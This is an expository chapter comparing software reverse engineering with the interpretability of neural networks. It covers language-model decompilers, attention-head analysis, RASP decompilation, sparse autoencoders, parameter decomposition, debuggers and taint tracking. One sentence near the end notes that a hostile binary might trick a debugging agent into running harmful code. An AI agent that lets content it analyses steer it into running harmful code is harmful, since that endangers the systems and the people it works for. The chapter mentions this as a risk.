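### Language models as decompilers

A language model can write C directly from the disassembled instructions, or it can tidy up the output of a conventional decompiler. *LLM4Decompile* tried both approaches. Tan and colleagues took 164 short programming problems, compiled the solutions at four levels of optimisation, and counted a decompilation as successful if the recovered code compiled and passed the problem's tests. They then repeated the test on obfuscated versions. These are the average success rates, with models of 6.7 billion parameters:

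| | Not obfuscated | Flattened | Bogus control flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | 20.1% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Model working from instructions | 45.4% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| Model refining Ghidra's output | 52.7% | 5.2% | 11.6% |

Ghidra's score of 20% understates its usefulness, because its output is meant for reading and often won't compile. Both models still did much better than Ghidra on ordinary code, but either obfuscation cut their success rates by over 70%. On flattened code, Ghidra did slightly better alone than with the refining model. The test problems were also easy. On functions from real projects, the model that worked from instructions succeeded only 18% of the time.

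A larger refining model, with 22 billion parameters, reached 64% on the unobfuscated problems. The comparison by Doria and colleagues suggests that models have improved a great deal since 2024, but it is less clear how outdated the obfuscation result is. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, still list obfuscation as a main obstacle, but part of their evidence is the 2024 experiment, and they note that many studies leave out obfuscated binaries. *SoK* sorts 224 of its 246 papers into 22 types of task, and none of those 224 has undoing obfuscation as its main task. Over half are about detecting malware, sorting it into families or finding similar code, and only 12 are about decompilation.

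Models haven't replaced the older tools. All the AI agents that Radey and colleagues reviewed work from decompiled code, usually from Ghidra or IDA Pro. That code is long, and agents that divide it into chunks can lose track of functions defined elsewhere. One study used models to look for malware in software updates. Its 104 binaries took 100 million to 500 million tokens per model, even after the researchers removed the code that matched exactly.

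Language models also invent structure that isn't in the program, an error conventional decompilers make less often. Ghidra's version of the nested loops was ugly but mostly kept the logic. GPT-4o, given the same function, wrote clean code that treated a simple list of numbers as a two-dimensional grid. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, reviewed 48 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that this sort of invention remains a regular problem. One remedy is to use feedback on the generated code to correct it over several rounds, as in *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), which criticises most existing systems for writing the whole function in one pass.

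### Reading attention heads from the weights

The weights of a network are hard to interpret, but they are much easier to parse than a binary. The file stores each matrix with its shape and usually a name, with no code mixed in with the data. A standard transformer also performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token, so the calculation for one token always ends.

For the small network, ReLU(3x − 22) − 2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20), it isn't hard at all. The three neurons become active at x = 22/3, 7 and 20/3. Between those points the output is a straight line, so the whole network decompiles to this:

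```
if x <= 20/3:     output = 0
elif x <= 7:      output = 3x - 20
elif x <= 22/3:   output = 22 - 3x
else:             output = 0
```

This covers every input at once, including 7.1. In principle, the same method works for any network built only from ReLU neurons. But the number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and a list of billions of cases would explain very little.

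Attention heads allow a different shortcut. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied transformers with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. A head contains a query matrix Q, a key matrix K and a matrix V that determines what it moves. In the first layer, leaving aside positions and rescaling, each token t enters as a fixed list of numbers, its embedding e(t). The head scores the relevance of an earlier token b to the current token a by multiplying e(a) by Q and e(b) by K, and then combining the two results into one number:

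score(a, b) = e(a)ᵀ Qᵀ K e(b)

All of this is multiplication by fixed matrices, so an analyst can do it in advance for every pair of tokens. If E is the matrix of all the embeddings, EᵀQᵀKE is a table of the head's attention scores between tokens. If U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into scores for the next token, UVE is a table of how attending to each token changes those scores.

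Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let Q, V and U leave their inputs unchanged, while K swaps the two numbers and triples them. The tables are then:

| Current token | Score for an earlier A | Score for an earlier B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 |

| Token found | Effect on the score of A | Effect on the score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 |
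| B | 0 | +1 |

We can tell from the weights, without running the network, that the head attends to the other token and makes it more likely to come next. After the text "BA", it puts about 95% of its attention on the B and 5% on the A, so it mostly predicts B.

In a real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, though an analyst can search it for the largest. Heads after the first layer pose a bigger problem because they read the sum of everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, instead of plain embeddings. There is therefore a separate table for each route information could have taken. Elhage and colleagues could follow these routes through two layers and found induction heads this way, which rely on a head in an earlier layer.

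### Decompiling a transformer

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A program called Tracr compiles RASP into transformer weights. Later, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presented a decompiler that translates transformers into a version of RASP. In this version, `select` scores pairs of positions, as Q and K do, and `aggregate` uses the scores to take a weighted average over the text so far. Another operation applies a function at each position, like an MLP layer, and `project` converts a variable into scores for the next token.

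The decompiler first translates the whole network. It creates a variable for each route through the layers and fills in the matrices with products like EᵀQᵀKE. The only obstacle to an exact translation is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it, by a factor that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact if a fixed factor can replace this one, then test whether a fixed factor comes close enough in each trained model.

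An exact translation isn't necessarily readable, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. The program has 56 lines for a one-layer model with four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model with four heads per layer.

The decompiler therefore prunes the program, learning which parts it can remove while keeping the output close to the original model's. It replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules where it can, such as "the two tokens are equal". This step involves running the model on many examples, so it isn't static. Huang and colleagues count the result as a success if, on at least 90% of test inputs, the program gives the same answer as the model at every position that matters.

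Both of those models had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and both shrank to three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

With nothing selected, the first line averages over all positions equally, so `a1` holds each character's share of the string. The second line uses that share as the character's score, and the last line converts the scores into probabilities.

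Huang and colleagues expected to be able to decompile a model into a program only if it had learned a general method, so they trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalized to the longer inputs, and every model that did could be decompiled. On the other three tasks (binary addition, copying text with repeats, and telling whether a string has an even number of ones), no model generalized and none could be decompiled.

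They also trained ten more models for each of the eight tasks, differing only in their random starting weights:

| Task | Coped with longer inputs | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of ones or zeros | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three such majorities, interleaved | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
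| Copying, no token repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse, no token repeated | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no pair of neighbours repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Coping with longer inputs and being decompilable clearly go together, but not perfectly. In a further set of 17 simple formal languages, models coped with longer inputs on 14, and only 9 of those decompiled. One failure was on strings of correctly matched brackets nested up to three deep, although the decompiler succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues regard a failure to decompile as a finding about the model, but the bracket example makes it risky to draw broad conclusions from such a failure. The depth-three model failed to decompile because a fixed factor couldn't replace its layer normalisation, and it may still have used a simple method.

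A program can also pass the 90% threshold and still miss the behaviour that matters. One that always returns 0 agrees with `check` on all but one of 4.3 billion inputs, but it misses the only input where `check` returns something else. Most of the tasks in the table are harder to pass this way, because the program has to get a whole sequence right. But agreement on typical inputs would show much less for a language model, where the behaviour of interest might be rare. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their method extends to whole language models, which they think are unlikely to be expressible as simple RASP programs.

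### Training for readability

Software companies usually ask programmers to write clear code rather than reverse engineer unreadable programs later. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at OpenAI. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

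To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a much later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

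A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. After reading this from the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their explanation than a tidy diagram, because they used it to predict a failure that nobody had designed the task to show.

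The researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have found it without already having the task in mind. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so the method can't produce a readable frontier model. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that weights in dense models can't. This readability seems to come from the sparse training, so an analyst who receives an ordinary model doesn't get it.

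### Putting a shuffled network back in order

Ordinary training does leave some regularities in the weights. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle in which it split a network into its 97 layers and shuffled them. The network had 48 blocks, each with an input layer and an output layer, followed by one final layer. Solvers also received 10,000 rows of data with the original network's predictions. In *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Park (2026) found the correct arrangement out of about 10^122 possibilities.

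Park first had to match each input layer to its output layer. Each block adds its result to the signal passing through it. Training tends to keep the signal's size steady, so a block has to cancel part of the signal as it adds to it. If W_in and W_out are the weights of a block's two layers, this produces negative numbers along the diagonal of the product W_out·W_in. Park scored every possible pair by dividing the absolute value of the diagonal's sum by the overall size of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Correct pairs scored at least 1.76 and wrong pairs at most 0.58, so Park could match all 48 from the weights alone.

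The weights alone weren't enough to find the exact order of the blocks. Sorting the blocks by the size of their output weights gave a rough order. Park then ran the network on the data and swapped neighbouring blocks whenever this brought its output closer to the original predictions. After 72 swaps, the output matched the predictions exactly.

The negative diagonal worked as a beacon. Park found it by training a similar network and looking at its weights, much as Nanda suggests finding beacons. The diagonal shows which pieces belong together but not what they compute. Even with the network fully restored, Park couldn't work out what its 48 inputs measured, and suspected that the data might be synthetic.

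## Recovering variables in memory and features in activations

Disassembly shows what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not what the numbers stored there represent. Memory is one long row of bytes, with nothing to mark where the programmer's variables, such as a counter or a list of names, begin and end. The analyst has to recover those boundaries before the instructions make much sense. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem with activations, and much of their recent work has focused on it.

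### Working out types from use

According to *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a compiled program keeps some variables in registers and others on the stack, the area for each function's local variables. A stack variable is located by its distance from an address held in a register. The remaining variables are at fixed addresses or in memory that the program requests as it runs. To recover the variables, a tool tracks these addresses and treats accesses to the same bytes as one variable. Optimisation makes this harder because one register may hold an address at the start of a function and an integer at the end.

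The tool then infers each variable's type from how the program uses it. The function below takes a pointer (an address) to a structure, a group of variables stored side by side. This structure holds a count and a pointer to a list of texts, and the function prints the last text.

```c
struct list {
    int    count;
    char **items;
};

void print_last(struct list *p) {
    puts(p->items[p->count - 1]);
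}
```

Compiled for the same kind of processor as `check`, it becomes four instructions:

```
movsxd rax, dword ptr [rdi]              ; rax = 4 bytes at p, signed
mov    rcx, qword ptr [rdi + 8]          ; rcx = 8 bytes at p + 8
mov    rdi, qword ptr [rcx + rax*8 - 8]  ; rdi = 8 bytes from the list
jmp    puts                              ; print the text at rdi
```

The argument arrives in `rdi`. The code uses it as an address twice, so it is a pointer. It reads 4 bytes at offset 0 and 8 bytes at offset 8, which suggests a structure with two fields. The code never reads bytes 4 to 7, which are probably padding, since compilers normally place an 8-byte value at an address divisible by 8.

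The third instruction uses the second field as an address and multiplies the first field by 8 to find a position after it. The second field therefore points to an array of 8-byte items, and the first field counts or indexes them. The library function `puts` is documented to take the address of a text, so each item must be such an address and the second field has the type `char **`. An analyst would now name the fields, perhaps `count` and `items`. Library calls can also suggest names. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes tools that name the variables passed to `strcpy`, which copies text, after their roles as source and destination.

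The structure might have more fields that leave no trace in this function. In *TRex*, Bosamiya, Woo and Parno (2025) show that no tool can always recover the original types. For example, a function that returns the address of the i-th character in a text compiles to the same instructions as one that adds two 64-bit integers. The rest of the program may resolve the ambiguity, but they argue that one can construct similar examples for whole programs.

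Bosamiya and colleagues rejected the source code as the standard, so their tool looks for types that fit the program's behaviour, whether or not the programmer used them. It records the operations applied to each value, such as 32-bit addition, and picks the nearest C type only at the end. Without the source code as a standard, they had to devise their own score. By that score, their tool beat Ghidra on 123 of 125 binaries, and its average was 23% higher.

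Sometimes an analyst can settle a type by experiment. If `print_last` only passed its second field to another function, an analyst could tell from its code that the field is 8 bytes wide, but not whether it holds an address or a number. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a type, then runs the function twice, changing only that field. In the paper's example, the field might point to a structure much like the one above, with a 4-byte length and a pointer. The function ran to the end when the field held a valid pointer, but when it held an ordinary number, the function crashed as soon as it used that number as an address.

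### How often the tools are right

Jiang and colleagues compared their system with three earlier tools, LLM4Decompile, ReSym and Idioms, which use fine-tuned language models and don't run the program. One test set, RealType, consists of functions with known types, compiled at four levels of optimisation. The other contains 4,280 functions from Windows components. These are the percentages each tool got right, with no layout scores for LLM4Decompile because it doesn't write out structure definitions:

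| | Layout of structures | Layout and all field names | Variable types | Variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealType: LLM4Decompile | – | – | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| RealType: ReSym | 23.4 | 4.3 | 32.4 | 26.1 |
| RealType: Idioms | 13.9 | 5.9 | 34.6 | 18.6 |
| RealType: LOHRE | 57.9 | 16.7 | 56.4 | 31.5 |
| Windows: LLM4Decompile | – | – | 18.6 | 12.2 |
| Windows: ReSym | 13.3 | 3.5 | 25.4 | 3.1 |
| Windows: Idioms | 2.2 | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
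| Windows: LOHRE | 35.6 | 11.5 | 41.9 | 30.6 |

LOHRE's test runs seem to contribute more to its lead than its newer, more general language model does. When the researchers turned off the test runs, its accuracy on layouts fell to 19.3% on RealType and 9.2% on Windows, below ReSym on both. On average, the test runs take nearly seven minutes and cost about three cents per function.

The scoring for names is strict and counts `readInput` as wrong if the original was `read_input`. People wouldn't do well on this test either. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBENCH*, cite a finding that two developers independently choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time. They gave credit for synonyms, but the seven open models they tested still did badly. Five scored above 0.1 out of 1 for variable names in unoptimised 64-bit code, and all seven scored around 0.05 once the compiler had optimised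 it. The models had 13 to 15 billion parameters and could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so larger ones may do much better.

### Why Olah thinks variables come first

Olah argues that working out what variables represent is the central task in reverse engineering networks too. He compares a weight to a line of code like `y = x + 5`, which a reader can't understand without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight's meaning depends on what the two activations it connects represent.

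A program's memory has too many possible states for anyone to understand it as a whole, so people divide it into variables. A layer's activations also have too many possible states, and Olah concludes that an analyst has to divide them into pieces that make sense independently. Unlike most networks, the attention-only transformers of the previous section don't need this division, because an analyst can describe what they do entirely in terms of input and output tokens.

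The argument seems to show that people can understand a network through its parts only if each part means something on its own, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network has such parts.

Olah gives one reason to hope that individual neurons represent single features. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. Similarly, a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes a network more likely to represent a feature with its own neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things.

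As a counterpoint, Yona remarks in Nanda's notes that software stores its inputs in standard ways. Reverse engineers therefore rarely face this problem in full. A program that opens an image stores a height and a width somewhere and performs familiar operations on them. In `print_last`, the published definition of `puts` settled the type of the whole list. In a transformer, only the input tokens and output scores have known meanings. This makes the comparison with software less encouraging, but it doesn't count against Olah's conclusion, because if the representations are harder to find, finding them is a larger share of the work.

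### Three features in two numbers

A network can store several features in the same neurons, which lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition. Variables in a program, by contrast, don't normally occupy the same bytes at the same time.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly round a circle:

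- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer stores the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2, which is interference, with either of the others.

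| Active features | Stored | Dot products for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, each reading is half the correct value, and with three, all the readings are zero. So the arrangement works well if the features are rarely active together. If the features are active independently, 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one when each feature is active on 1% of inputs, compared with 43% when each is active on half of them.

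Reading the neurons one at a time would be confusing here, because the first neuron changes whenever any of the three features is active. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned triangles like this one, among other shapes, without anyone designing them. For large models, superposition is still a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or just a useful way to think.

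### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, an analyst needs a method that can find more directions than there are neurons. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of the model under study. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and records the activations at one layer. Each recorded list of numbers, h, goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

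z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder turns h into a much longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of D, and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce this loss:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises active latents, and the researcher sets the weight of this penalty by choosing λ. The directions in D have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero. Crosscoders, a related design, learn one dictionary for several layers or models at once.

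In the example with three features, training could recover the features from the activations alone by setting the rows of W and the columns of D to the three directions, and b and c to zero. With these values, when only feature 1 is active, h is (1, 0), the encoder produces (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly.

The right dictionary doesn't always have the lowest loss. Suppose features 1 and 2 are sometimes active together, and the dictionary has room for a fourth latent. Reconstructing that pair exactly with the original three directions requires two latents active at strength 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. A fourth latent with the direction (1/2, √3/2) can reconstruct the pair alone and adds only λ. (Doubling the encoder's weights and setting every entry of b to −1 makes only the right latent active in each case.) Training would add this latent even though the layer represents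 no fourth feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them.

### Labels written by language models

A dictionary may have millions of latents, all of them unlabeled. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels, initially for single neurons. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active, with its activation marked at each token, and wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, given only the explanation and some text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

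Researchers now use the same approach on latents, often with a test that needs less compute. They give a model the label and a mixture of passages, and ask it which ones activate the latent. The result depends heavily on the passages. For example, a latent might be active only on French text but have the label "text that isn't in English". If all the other passages in the test are English, the label gets a perfect score even though it's wrong. Adding a few German passages would reveal the error, because they fit the label but don't activate the latent.

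Researchers can check names recovered from a binary by compiling the program with its debugging information and comparing the recovered names with the originals. Labels for latents are harder to judge because latents have no original names, so researchers have to test how well a label predicts when the latent is active. These tests don't show how the latent affects the model's output.

### Whether the features are real

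An analyst can test how a latent affects the output by changing its value and letting the model continue. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). One latent was active on mistakes in code. When they forced it to a high value while the model read correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. A latent that merely accompanied buggy code wouldn't have had these effects. Other researchers connect many latents into attribution graphs, which trace how the model arrives at an answer.

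Some dictionary latents are also surprisingly precise. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that tracked grammatical acceptability more accurately than the official labels of the test used to measure it. But they also describe how much a dictionary's reconstruction of activations leaves out. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

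There is also probably no single correct dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that larger ones contained information missing from smaller ones. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. It split a latent for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, which made that latent rather like the unwanted fourth latent above. In the same year, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents, and only 30% matched.

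*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a sparse description is unique only if the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as that no two directions are too similar. It adds that researchers don't really know whether trained dictionaries meet these conditions.

Bosamiya and colleagues responded to a similar difficulty with types in binaries by asking whether the types were useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took much the same approach to sparse autoencoders in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team compared an autoencoder's dictionary with a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts, was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were absent from its training data. No single latent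 did well, and a combination of about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Even a probe fitted to the autoencoder's copies of the activations did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one fitted to the activations themselves, so the copies had lost useful information. The team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

Results from 2026 are not much better. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for steering an astronomy model's output. Thirteen did worse than a baseline that takes very little compute, which subtracts the average activation on one group of inputs from the average on another. The results varied so much with the random starting weights that a study with one dictionary could have reached either conclusion, and how accurately a dictionary copied activations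 didn't predict whether it would work. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar gap between accuracy and interpretability. One improved design copied activations more accurately, but people who judged its latents without knowing which design they came from found them about as interpretable as the old ones.

These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't reveal a feature that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Their advice seems a fair reading of the evidence. An analyst can treat a latent as a suggestion to test, much like a reverse engineer's guessed type, but shouldn't assume the dictionary lists everything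 the network represents.

### Splitting the weights instead

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the network's variables. Sharkey and colleagues object that the mechanisms are in the weights, and that researchers must do further work to find the operations that connect the latents. Parameter decomposition instead starts with the weights, writing each matrix as a sum of simple pieces chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

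The matrix K from the two-token example in the previous section swaps two numbers and triples them. It splits into two pieces:

| Piece | Effect on (a, b) | On token A, (1, 0) | On token B, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3b, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Second | (0, 3a) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Sum, which is K | (3b, 3a) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |

The first piece contributes nothing on token A, so an analyst could delete it there without changing the result. The same is true of the second piece on token B. Each piece is therefore a separate operation that matters for one kind of input, more like a line of code than a variable.

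In a real model, training has to find the pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) requires them to add up to the original weights. For each input, a second small network estimates which pieces matter. The procedure then weakens the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays nearly the same, while a penalty keeps the number of necessary pieces low. Like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, this penalty is based on a guess about what makes a good division, so it could favour a wrong division.

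The method is much less proven on large models than sparse autoencoders are. The early experiments used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they could check the answers. Later in 2025, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They found pieces that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball, but these are far from explaining the whole model.

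## Debuggers, tracing and intervention in a running system

A debugger lets an analyst pause a program, read a variable to easily check a guess about what it holds, and change registers and memory before the program continues. GDB is the usual debugger on Linux. On Windows, malware analysts can use x64dbg, a free debugger for programs without source code. In Help Net Security's *x64dbg* (2024), its creator, Duncan Ogilvie, suggests that people like it because they can easily follow pointers and it automatically adds comments about what is in memory.

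Researchers can stop and alter a neural network in much the same way. The mechanics are easier than in software, but the results are harder to interpret.

### Stopping at an instruction

Intel and AMD processors have a one-byte instruction, `CC` in hexadecimal, that interrupts the program and hands control to a debugger. To set a breakpoint, the debugger temporarily writes this byte over the start of the instruction where the program should stop. For the comparison in `check`, the bytes change like this:

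```
before:  83 F8 1A    cmp eax, 26
after:   CC F8 1A    trap, then two leftover bytes
```

*how debuggers work part 2 breakpoints* (2011) builds a small debugger to show what happens when a program hits a breakpoint. When the processor reaches the breakpoint byte, `CC`, the operating system suspends the program and notifies the debugger. The debugger restores the original byte, `83`, and moves the instruction pointer, the register with the address of the next instruction, back by one byte, because the processor has already gone past the trap. The analyst can now inspect the suspended program. To resume, the debugger runs only the original instruction, writes `CC` again for next time and lets the program continue.

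The trap has to be short. If a two-byte trap replaced a one-byte instruction, it would also overwrite the first byte of the next instruction, and a program that jumped there would execute corrupted code.

This technique changes the program under study. GDB's *Breakpoint Handling* warns that this change can distort the behaviour of programs that examine themselves, though it calls such programs highly unusual. Some processors support hardware breakpoints, which leave the code unchanged. The debugger stores an address in a special register, and the processor stops when it reaches that address, but a processor has only a few of these registers.

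Suppose an analyst sets a breakpoint on the comparison in `check` and calls the function with different values of x. The register `eax` holds 5 when x = 0 and 8 when x = 1. These readings fit both 3x + 5 and x² + 2x + 5. When x = 2, the register holds 11, which rules out the quadratic because it would give 13. If the register keeps rising by 3 each time, the formula is 3x + 5, and the comparison with 26 succeeds when x = (26 − 5)/3 = 7.

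The disassembled code gives the same formula more directly. But if an obfuscator had spread the arithmetic over hundreds of instructions, the readings at the comparison would still be 5, 8 and 11.

A breakpoint is useful when the analyst knows which instruction to look at. If a value in memory changes for an unknown reason, the analyst can set a watchpoint, which stops the program when something accesses that memory. According to GDB's *Watchpoints*, a 32-bit x86 processor has four debug registers for watchpoints, each covering up to 4 bytes. For larger areas, GDB has to run the program one instruction at a time and check the value after each one, which is very slow.

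Once the program has stopped, the debugger can use the call stack to list the functions that have not yet returned, because each function call saves the address to return to. In Nanda's notes, Yona gives the example of stopping inside a program's decompression code. Seeing which functions led to that code gives hints about what they do.

### Hooks, instrumentation and recordings

Stopping the program at every call is impractical when a function runs thousands of times a minute. The analyst can instead attach a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the program reaches the function. Frida's *Welcome* describes a toolkit that injects JavaScript into running programs on Windows, macOS, Linux and phones.

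Frida's *Functions* tutorial uses a program that counts upwards and calls a function once a second to print the number. One script reports the number at each call. A second script replaces it with 1337 before the function prints it. The program prints 1281, 1282, then 1337 four times, and 1287 after the script stops. The counter kept increasing because the script changed only the copy passed to the function.

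Binary instrumentation extends this to single instructions. *Pin*, by Luk, Cohn and colleagues, describes an Intel tool that copies each stretch of code just before it runs, inserts the analyst's code into the copy, and runs only the copy. The program still sees the same addresses and values as it normally would. One example in the paper logs every write to memory in about 20 lines of code. Pin doesn't have to tell code from data as a disassembler does, because it follows the program as it runs and translates only the code that comes next.

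Another difficulty is that a program may behave differently each time it runs. Its behaviour can depend on network traffic, the clock or the order in which the operating system runs its threads, which are parts of the program that can run concurrently. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, which Mozilla developed to debug Firefox. While a program runs, rr records the results of its requests to the operating system and the exact points at which it was interrupted. During a replay, rr supplies the recorded results instead of making the requests again, and almost every value in registers and memory is the same as in the original run. Because rr runs only one thread at a time, highly parallel programs slow down a lot. Programs with little parallelism took less than twice as long to run.

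With a recording, the debugger can also run the program backwards, for instance from a wrong value to the instruction that wrote it. *OmniLink* (2026), a paper on a tool that checks whether concurrent systems follow their specifications, uses rr to investigate failures. The investigator stops the replay where the suspicious operation began, steps forward from there, and can examine values that nobody had thought to log.

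Language models can operate debuggers too. Radey and colleagues describe an agent with commands to set a breakpoint, continue, step and send GDB any other instruction. They think dynamic analysis is still difficult for models to do on their own because it is so interactive. They also worry about the lack of restrictions on such agents, since a hostile binary might trick one into running harmful code.

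### Following the input

Taint tracking shows which values in a run depend on a chosen input. The tool marks the input as tainted, and then marks every result that the program computes from a tainted value. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, use a program with three lines, here in simpler notation:

```
x = 2 * input()
y = 5 + x
goto y
```

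If the input is 20, x becomes 40 and y becomes 45, and both are tainted. The last line jumps to an address that comes from the input. An attacker who controls where a program jumps can often take it over, so the tracker stops the program at this point.

Taint tracking can mark too much or too little. The expression `x - x` is always 0, but a simple tracker marks the result because x is tainted. If `check` used `if (total == 26) return 1; else return 0;`, a simple tracker would leave the result unmarked because the constants 1 and 0 aren't tainted, even though the input determines which one it returns.

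Taint tracking would be nearly useless on a neural network, because each layer typically mixes all the values it receives and almost everything would be tainted after a layer or two. Analysts need to know how much each value matters, which they usually measure by changing the value and observing the effect.

### Reading and overwriting activations

Researchers attach hooks to networks much as Frida attaches them to functions. Nanda's library TransformerLens names a transformer's intermediate values and lets the researcher read or replace any of them during a run. Another library, nnsight, works with a wider range of networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and also set up a service that runs researchers' code on large open-weight models, for people who don't have the hardware to run them.

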